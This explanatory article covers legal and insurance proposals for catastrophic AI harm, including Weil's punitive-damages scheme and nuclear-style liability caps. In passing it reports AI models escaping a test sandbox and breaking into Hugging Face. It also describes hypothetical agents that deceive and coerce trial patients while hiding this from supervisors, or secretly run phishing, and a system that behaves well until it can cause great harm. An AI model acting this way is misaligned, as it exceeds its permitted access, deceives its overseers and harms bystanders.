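# Liability for catastrophic AI harms and how it affects oversight of developers

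## Why ordinary liability may fail when an AI catastrophe exceeds what a developer can pay

Liability law determines what a company owes if an AI system it built injures people, destroys property or shuts down a business. The company or its insurer can pay for most such harms. In a catastrophic loss, however, one event causes more harm than the responsible company can pay for. An AI agent that disabled a power grid, or a model that helped someone start an epidemic, could cause tens of billions of dollars of damage or kill many people.

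Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the companies most exposed to claims of this size. Lawyers, economists and lawmakers disagree about whether the law should settle in advance who bears a catastrophic loss, which could fall on the developer, its insurers, the AI industry as a whole, taxpayers or the victims. The choice affects how much victims recover and may also affect how closely anyone watches the developer before an accident.

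### What liability is for

Liability compensates victims and deters harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to take more care to prevent them. Care here means anything the developer itself spends or gives up to make harm less likely, such as testing for longer or delaying a release.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would have secured the environment better. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, so the hospital would need to prove only that the agent caused the loss. Under product liability, a diagnostic model that regularly recommended fatal doses might count as a defective product, and in Europe a patient could then claim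 without proving that anyone at the developer was careless.

These rules say who owes the money. A large loss also raises the question of who bears which slice of it, and several legal and financial devices exist to divide it:

- The *retention* is the first part of a loss, which the developer or its private insurer bears before any shared or public money comes in.
- A *pool* spreads the next part across an industry. Members may contribute in advance, or they may owe a *retrospective premium*, a payment that falls due only after an accident at any one of them.
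- A *federal backstop* is government money that pays losses above what private insurers and the industry have covered.
- An *indemnity* is a promise by one party, often the government, to pay damages that another party owes.
- A *liability cap* is a legal maximum on what a defendant, or an industry, must pay for one event.

In a hypothetical $100 billion loss, a developer and its insurer might pay the first $500 million, an industry pool the next $20 billion and the government the next $50 billion. If a cap ended everyone's obligations there, victims would bear the remaining $29.5 billion.

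Private insurance alone has trouble covering the largest losses. Insurers manage large risks by pooling premiums from many customers whose losses are roughly independent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that AI losses are not independent, because thousands of unrelated companies run the same few models. One defect could hit all of them at once, so an insurer with a thousand policyholders would be as exposed as if it had insured a single very large one.

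Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the liable party's solvency limits what it pays in practice, whatever a court orders. This limit applies to a developer even where no statute caps its liability.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Its victims are then not fully compensated. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that the threat of damages also becomes a weaker deterrent before any accident occurs. A person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

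The argument fits in one expression, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses in nearly this form. Under strict liability, and without insurance, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, H is the harm an accident would do and A is the firm's assets. The term min(H, A) means the smaller of the two. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × H, which counts all of the harm. The two expressions match when the firm can pay in full and come apart when it cannot.

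Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and a developer has three options for care. The table uses hypothetical figures to compare a firm that must pay in full with a firm that has $10 billion of assets.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to a firm that pays in full | Expected cost to a firm with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $100 million |
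| $100 million | 0.5% | $600 million | $150 million |
| $300 million | 0.2% | $500 million | $320 million |

The firm that pays in full spends $300 million on precautions, because that minimizes its total cost. The firm with $10 billion minimizes its own cost by spending nothing. Its first $100 million of precautions would cut the expected harm to society by $500 million, but would cut its own expected payment by only $50 million. As a result, the chance of a catastrophe is five times higher than at the better-funded firm.

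In this example, a firm spends $100 million on care once its assets pass $20 billion and $300 million once they pass about $67 billion, so it can behave well with less than the full $100 billion. Its care rises in steps because it has only three options. Shavell shows that when a firm can vary its care by small amounts, care rises with assets and stays below the best level until assets equal the harm.

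A statutory cap has the same role in the formula as the developer's assets. A $15 billion cap would not affect the firm with $10 billion, which could not pay more than that anyway. For a firm that could pay the whole $100 billion, the same cap would reduce the best choice from spending $300 million on care to spending nothing. A cap therefore weakens deterrence only if it is lower than what the developer could otherwise pay.

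Low assets also distort a firm's decision whether to run a project. The $10 billion firm profits from running a project without precautions if the project earns it more than $100 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

A is harder to estimate for a frontier developer, because it should be the amount courts could collect after the accident. A developer with a high market value might be able to sell shares and pay an enormous judgment, so it would not be judgment-proof for that loss. But a valuation that rests on future sales could collapse if the public lost trust in the product, and, as Shavell notes, companies can shield some assets from liability. The example illustrates a real danger but does not show how large it is for any particular company.

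#### Does negligence do better?

In the 1986 model, a negligence rule can lead some firms to take more care than strict liability would, because a firm that takes the required care escapes liability entirely. Under strict liability, care only makes liability less likely. A firm with $50 billion of assets would then minimize its total expected cost, at $350 million, by spending $100 million on care. If courts instead applied a negligence rule requiring $300 million of care, the firm would comply, because it would pay $300 million and owe nothing more. A firm with $10 billion would spend nothing on care under either rule, because its expected loss of $100 million is less than the cost of compliance.

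MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputes the ranking. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money, but MacMinn finds that if care does cost money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. One mechanism that can raise care in this case is that a firm can't lose in court what it has already spent on precautions, so precautions effectively cost it less. Shavell accepts the mechanism but considers it less important when accidents are unlikely, and the example supports this. A $10 billion firm that spent $300 million on precautions would have $9.7 billion left to lose, so its expected payment would fall from $20 million to $19.4 million.

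The larger difficulty with negligence in AI is practical, since the rule works this well only if courts can determine how much care the developer should have taken and whether it took that much.

#### Why insurance does not solve the problem by itself

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. For the $10 billion firm that takes no precautions, full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave with the victims. A firm that dislikes risk may still buy cover if its assets are high enough, but Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk never will if its assets are less than the harm it could cause.

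The law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can observe the developer's care and set the premium accordingly, the $10 billion firm faces the same costs as the firm that pays in full, and it spends $300 million on care. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm spends nothing on care. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer can easily check that a utility has installed a safety device but may not know how well it trains its operators. Compulsory insurance could then make the utility less careful, since without insurance it would at least risk losing its own assets.

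Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. According to press reports cited by CSIS, OpenAI has no more than $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks.

Shavell considers other remedies, each with limits. Lawmakers could bar firms below a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some firms whose activity does more good than expected harm. They could extend liability to parent companies, which helps if the parent has money and controls the subsidiary. Safety regulation can require precautions, but it depends on the regulator knowing which ones to require. A firm that follows the rules also still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may take on too many risky projects.

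### Where the law stands in late 2026

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents define how careful AI companies must be or who pays for damage by a rogue agent, even as senior figures in and around the Trump administration argue for existing liability law over new rules. Responsibility is hard to divide because the developer and the user both shape what a model does. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers had any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

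An incident in July 2026 shows how little power a victim may have to get redress from a developer. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CSIS observes that Hugging Face had little explicit leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. The damage was small, but victims who had no contract with the developer would face the same uncertainty after a disaster.

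#### Contracts with customers

Customers' contracts mostly protect the developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and they apply the limit to claims in negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. OpenAI's (2025) services agreement for businesses sets the same 12-month limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A business that paid $2 million a year for a model and suffered $500 million of direct damage could recover only $2 million, unless an exception applied.

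Both companies promise to cover third-party claims that their services infringe intellectual property. Neither makes a similar promise for claims over death, injury or cyberattacks. CSIS finds that even large customers accept these terms because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

A contract cannot waive the rights of people who never signed it, so a bystander injured by an AI system can still sue the developer for the full amount. But the contract can require the customer to reimburse the developer. OpenAI's agreement, for example, requires customers to indemnify the company against third-party claims related to the applications they build on its models. This helps OpenAI only if the customer can pay, and a customer with few assets will become judgment-proof at a lower level of damages than OpenAI would.

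#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI harm easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

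A national decree in Italy, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

The EU does have a revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from its updates, or from its failure to supply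 necessary safety updates. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive removes all the financial caps of the old regime.

The directive covers less of a catastrophic loss than this suggests. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a hospital or a power company could not. It covers harm to people but not purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains in discussing AI agents that lose their users' money. It applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so a model that escaped during internal testing would seem to fall outside it. Manufacturers also keep a "development risks" defence, which frees them from liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may depart from this defence only under strict conditions. Removing the caps also does not help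 claimants recover losses that the defendant cannot afford to pay.

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text stated, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law, and many were slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third had published draft bills by June. In late October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

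On 8 October 2026, the United Kingdom's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, opened a consultation about treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. According to a Legal 500 article, the Commission will probably publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

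### Why the choice of payer may change oversight

Oversight intensity means how often, how deeply and with what powers outsiders examine a developer's models and safety practices. These outsiders may be regulators, insurers or licensed private verifiers. They use oversight to find out whether the developer's care, meaning what it does to prevent harm, is enough.

The worked example suggests why oversight depends on who pays for the harm. The $10 billion firm that spends nothing on care creates $1 billion of expected harm and bears $100 million of it. The other $900 million falls on whoever bears the losses above $10 billion. If the firm spent $300 million on care, that $900 million would shrink to $180 million, a saving of $720 million for whoever bears those losses, but the firm would be $220 million worse off. An insurer or a government that bore those losses could afford to send inspectors,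 require tests before a release and charge less to a developer that passed them.

Under ordinary liability, losses beyond what the developer can pay fall on the victims. They have the most to gain from better precautions, but they do not know in advance that they will be harmed, and they have no right to examine a model before its release. A court can examine the developer's conduct on their behalf only after the harm has happened.

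Shifting the loss from a developer to an insurer or government does not guarantee that either will inspect the developer. An insurer may find it cheaper to raise its premiums or exclude AI from its policies than to employ people who understand frontier models. A government can give its inspectors powers that no insurer has, but the officials who decide how often to inspect do not pay for the loss themselves. If the government also charges every developer the same amount for its protection, a good inspection result saves a developer no money.

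## Making developers liable for the full risk, including harm no court could compensate

One way to deal with losses a developer couldn't afford to cover is to make the developer pay for the risk before the catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for this since January 2024. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason for caution.

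Under Weil's proposal, developers would be strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Developers would also have to carry insurance, with the required amount rising with their models' capabilities. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for a talk Weil gave that February, lists the same three measures.

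### Strict liability for dangerous AI activity

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) expects negligence by AI developers to be extremely difficult to prove, partly because courts do not treat "not building the system" as a reasonable precaution. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares the developer to an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer followed established safety practices.

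American product liability would not help much, as Weil explained in the AI safety podcast episode *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). Most serious AI failures would count as design defects, so the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The victim could not show this if nobody knew how to build a safe system.

Weil relies instead on an old doctrine about abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he notes that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful. The doctrine covers uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals could qualify. He told AXRP that courts could apply the doctrine to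 AI without departing far from existing law, but were unlikely to do so by default.

Legislatures could make developers strictly liable by statute. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which addresses cases where an AI system does something wrongful and no human is at fault. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails. Under the bill, the developer would be strictly liable once a victim proved that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

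*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would apply strict liability only to very large harms. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. The bill would also void contracts that require other companies to indemnify a frontier developer.

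This threshold excludes the smaller accidents that Weil's punitive damages depend on. Victims of an accident that did $900 million of property damage and met none of the other tests would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute's summary of the bill also mentions no insurance requirement, so a developer without enough assets would still be unable to pay damages for the harms the bill covers.

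### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In the central example in Weil's work, a company tells an AI system to recruit patients for a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue.

The harm is small enough for a court to compensate. But the people who deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, and they could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the much larger harm that it risked. The calculation has three steps, shown here with hypothetical figures:

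1. Estimate the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. If deploying a model creates a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion.
2. Estimate the chance of a related accident that a court could compensate. Suppose it is 10%.
3. Divide the expected harm by that chance. The result is $10 billion, which the developer would owe in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened.

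A 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. If the developer halved the risk of catastrophe, it would save $500 million in expected damages. If it halved only the chance of the smaller accident, the award would double to $20 billion and the developer would save nothing on punitive damages.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

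S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, or $1 billion in the example. CP is the compensation due to the victims, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. If the smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $10 million of damage, CT is $1 million. CP is $10 million, which is ten times CT, so the victims' punitive damages are ten times N, or $10 billion.

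Weil does not apply the formula consistently. He defines CT as expected harm, but also writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system actually did. On that reading, CT would be $10 million and the punitive damages would total only $1 billion. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) includes an example that also does not divide by the probability of the accident. In it, 100 trial patients each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil awards the patients $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each. If the accident that harmed the patients had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to bear the full risk.

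The last part of the formula directs more of the damages to accidents closely related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the victim's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the harms that courts could compensate.

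Suppose a medical model might deceive patients or miscalculate their doses, and both do the same expected harm. Deception has an elasticity of 1 and dosing errors have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Of the $1 billion in expected punitive damages, about $833 million would attach to deception and $167 million to dosing errors. The developer would have much more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

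### Why the damages need insurance behind them

Punitive damages reduce the judgment-proof problem, because $10 billion is far easier to collect than $10 trillion, but they do not remove it. A $10 billion award might still exceed the developer's assets. A developer that could pay only $4 billion would face an expected cost of $400 million, so it would ignore 60% of the catastrophic risk. If the chance of smaller accidents were 1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which would be even harder to collect.

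The insurance requirement would make a developer pay for the risk when it deployed the model, even if no accident ever happened, provided the policy covered punitive damages as well as compensation. An insurer facing a 10% chance of a $10 billion claim would charge at least $1 billion.

Weil would let a developer deploy a potentially dangerous model only if it could persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or its investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. He argues that this requirement would also help when a developer's leaders do not believe in catastrophic risk, because the threat of damages would not worry them much but they would still have to convince a more cautious insurer.

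It is uncertain how much cover insurers could provide. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion for what insurers could cover. He suggested that courts start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that could show it had bought more insurance. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would deal with risks up to that amount, and courts would count only larger risks when calculating punitive damages.

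Insurance cannot replace liability in this scheme. Weil and Arnold (2025), responding to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, point out that a company that does not expect to owe damages has no reason to insure against them. Even if the law made it buy a policy, the premium would not reflect the harm its models might do.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) describes how the insurance policies might work. They would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected jump in capabilities would lead the insurer to reassess the risk. Insurers would base premiums on training compute, safety evaluations and how the developer deploys its models, and would charge more where the evidence was unclear.

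He also concedes that an extreme catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the premium is unlikely to reflect that part of the risk. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

### Why this position rejects caps and indemnities

In the example, a law that capped the developer's liability at $1 billion would cut its expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million. A free government indemnity for everything above $1 billion would affect the developer the same way, but victims would recover more.

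The best-known American model for a liability cap is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to the limit. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can protect the public even if operators do not bear the full risk. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers or their private insurers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

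Trout, who favors a cap, argues that developers' spending on safety will not keep rising with their liability. He thinks a cap well above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers any more careful than a lower cap would. Neither he nor Weil has data on how developers would respond to liabilities of that size. They also disagree about whether less development would be a bad result. Weil told AXRP that if a developer saw a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better tools to examine the model.

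Weil has since become more open to spreading the largest losses beyond the developer that caused them. His July 2026 article suggests that all frontier developers could owe part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as nuclear operators do under Price-Anderson. He also accepts that public money could help pay for harm beyond what private insurers can cover, noting that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private pool could pay. But he still wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, so developers would continue to pay for catastrophic risk even if public money were available.

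### Oversight without a regulator choosing the safety measures

Strict liability lets the developer decide how to make its models safer. Weil argues that developers know more about frontier models than any government agency does, and that rules written in advance will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A negligence rule would only push developers to adopt well-established practices. Under strict liability, a developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including new safety research or a delayed release.

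Insurers would do most of the outside checking. Weil expects them to hire technical experts, monitor developers while the policy is in force, and continue coverage only if developers fix the problems found. He prefers insurers to verifiers that developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses money if it wrongly judges a developer to be safe.

Insurers would have the strongest reason to check for failures that could lead to ordinary claims, but Weil thinks these checks would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He argues that the weakened safeguards and breached containment behind the Hugging Face break-in would also occur in the worst scenarios.

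The government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. Weil says neither task requires the government to judge which models are safe. But he told the AXRP podcast that a regulator might base the required cover on the worst harm a system could do, and estimating that harm would require considerable technical knowledge.

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks. He considers this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover those risks. Under Weil's scheme, a developer that tested a model for dangerous capabilities could produce evidence that a jury later used to award higher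 damages against it.

Weil's rules offer some protection against this. Juries would consider what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, and insurers would charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate. Both safeguards work only if outsiders notice what the developer failed to test. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

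Weil also accepts that some problems need other policies. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI might take less care in order to stay ahead, but no court would hold Meta liable if an accident resulted. Liability also does little to protect model weights from government hackers whom developers cannot stop. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that liability alone cannot solve public good problems. Safety research is one example, since it benefits all developers, whether or not they helped pay for it.

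### Could courts make it work?

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections to the punitive damages. One is that they would be unprecedented, might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution and would require a change across all of tort law. Weil agrees that the obstacles are large. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to approve awards many times the compensation. In his clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, and courts could not change the rules for AI alone.

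Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages would not deter enough, and that this purpose does not depend on malice. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts did not adopt it, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his. He puts more hope in legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and warn developers about what they might owe. He thinks the warning would address much of the constitutional concern about fair notice. It would not obviously settle the separate concern about the size of the awards.

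Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller accidents related to the catastrophic risk. Weil suggests that an AI system might scam people to gather resources, or take over a server, before its operators shut it down. If the rule were already in a statute, it could work without any such accidents happening, provided developers thought they were likely.

But a system might behave well until it was able to do enormous harm. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if developers and insurers expect few such warnings. If a related accident had only a 0.1% chance, the award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The elasticities in the formula are meant to remove the reward for doing this, but courts would have to estimate them too.

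Trout also objects that courts' estimates would be erratic and would leave out much of the available information. Weil proposes that experts test the model for specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model could take it and the chance that the model would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm across the routes would give a minimum for N. The jury would then choose a figure from the range of estimates a reasonable person could have made when the developer trained or deployed the model.

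Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes but argues that errors matter little if they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This holds only if developers can pay the high awards. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is $10 billion, but a developer that can pay at most $10 billion would pay only $6 billion on average. Erratic awards would therefore weaken deterrence even if juries were right on average, unless insurance covered the largest ones.

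He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury would know how the system failed. But his own rules limit how much this helps. Experts can use the accident to decide which risks to examine, but not to revise their estimate of how likely those risks were, because the developer did not know about the accident when it made its decision.

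A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that raises damages for each item on a checklist of dangerous features that applies to the accident. Weil finds this version arbitrary because many of the features are matters of degree, but he would support a law requiring juries to use a better formula if someone devised one.

Finally, Trout argues that punitive damages wouldn't make clear to developers what they should fix, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions. Insurance is the most promising answer, because an insurer could tell a developer which precautions would lower its premium. But premiums are unlikely to reflect the worst risks directly, so an insurer would account for those risks mainly if it expected courts to award large damages for near misses. If it thought good lawyers could defeat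 claims for those damages, it would have little reason to include them in the premium.

### Would liability deter useful AI?

The broader objection to Weil's position is that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that differing state liability rules would discourage such innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that strict liability requires no particular safety procedure, so a developer would not have to follow different procedures in different states.

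Weil's main reply concerns people who never chose to take the risk. Customers harmed by a model can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, but a company attacked by someone else's AI agent has no such choice, and the price of the model does not include the harm. He argues that making the developer pay would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it.

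This reply is less convincing when a project also benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, provide $3 billion of benefits to others, such as medical discoveries that other companies could use freely, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion and cancel the project. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of such benefits. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, the project would go ahead if the government paid the developer more than $1 billion.

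Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury. Even if strict liability made AI safer than a negligence rule would, potential victims could be worse off if the extra safety was worth less to them than the extra cost.

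## Copying nuclear power, with capped liability, a shared insurance pool and a federal backstop

Other proposals would keep strict liability for AI catastrophes but limit what a developer can owe and spread the largest losses across the industry and the government. They are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress recognized that potential accident liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive and thwart nuclear energy development. Congress also wanted victims to have a reliable source of compensation.

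### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, makes their owners arrange most of the money for accident claims in advance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025. Each nuclear power site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, and reactors at the same site share one policy. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this coverage in 2025, or 0.3% of the amount insured. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this insurance.

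If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator helps pay the rest through a retrospective premium. Operators owe the same amount for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. In a $10 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and the industry would pay $100 million for each reactor. Most of that money would come from companies that were not involved in the accident.

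Published totals for the scheme's funds range from about $13 billion to more than $16 billion, mainly because they include different components. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists these components, the last of which is a 5% surcharge that operators owe if a court finds that claims may exceed the other funds.

| What the total includes | Amount added | Running total |
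|---|---|---|
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Private insurance at the site of the accident | $500 million | $15.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums | about $750 million | about $16.3 billion |

The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024) gives $16.1 billion, which matches the same calculation with 94 reactors. The lower figures are older. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the NRC's report to Congress, put the total at $13.4 billion in October 2020. The NRC has since raised the retrospective premiums for inflation and the private insurance from $450 million to $500 million.

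Victims of a very large accident might wait years for money from the shared insurance pool. Operators can be charged at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the industry would contribute at most about $2.3 billion a year and would need almost seven years to pay the full amount.

Operators owe nothing above $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Price-Anderson commits Congress only to consider further compensation for victims, which is weaker than a guaranteed federal backstop, and the Act does not specify a source of funding. The government made a firmer promise in 1957, when it offered an indemnity of $500 million on top of the $60 million that private insurers could supply. In 1975, Congress began to reduce the government's share as the industry's own cover grew. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the indemnity effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed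 the 80th of them.

The costs of a severe accident could exceed the cap. The American Nuclear Society cites estimates of $6 billion to $57 billion for the off-site costs of severe accidents at American plants. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because the scheme would collect retrospective premiums separately for each of the three damaged reactors. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, since operators do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less and take longer.

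The industry has never had to use the second layer. The most expensive American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the first layer covered all of it. Insurers arrived the next day and soon began advancing living expenses to families who had left the area. The accident showed that insurers could pay quickly, but no accident has tested whether operators would pay billions of dollars for a competitor's failure.

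### Why claims go to the operator

A reactor accident might involve a faulty valve, a design error and a contractor's mistake, and under ordinary law victims could sue every company involved. The Price-Anderson Act instead makes the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover anyone legally responsible. Victims can bring their claims to the operator, and a single federal court hears all the cases. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also has to waive most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

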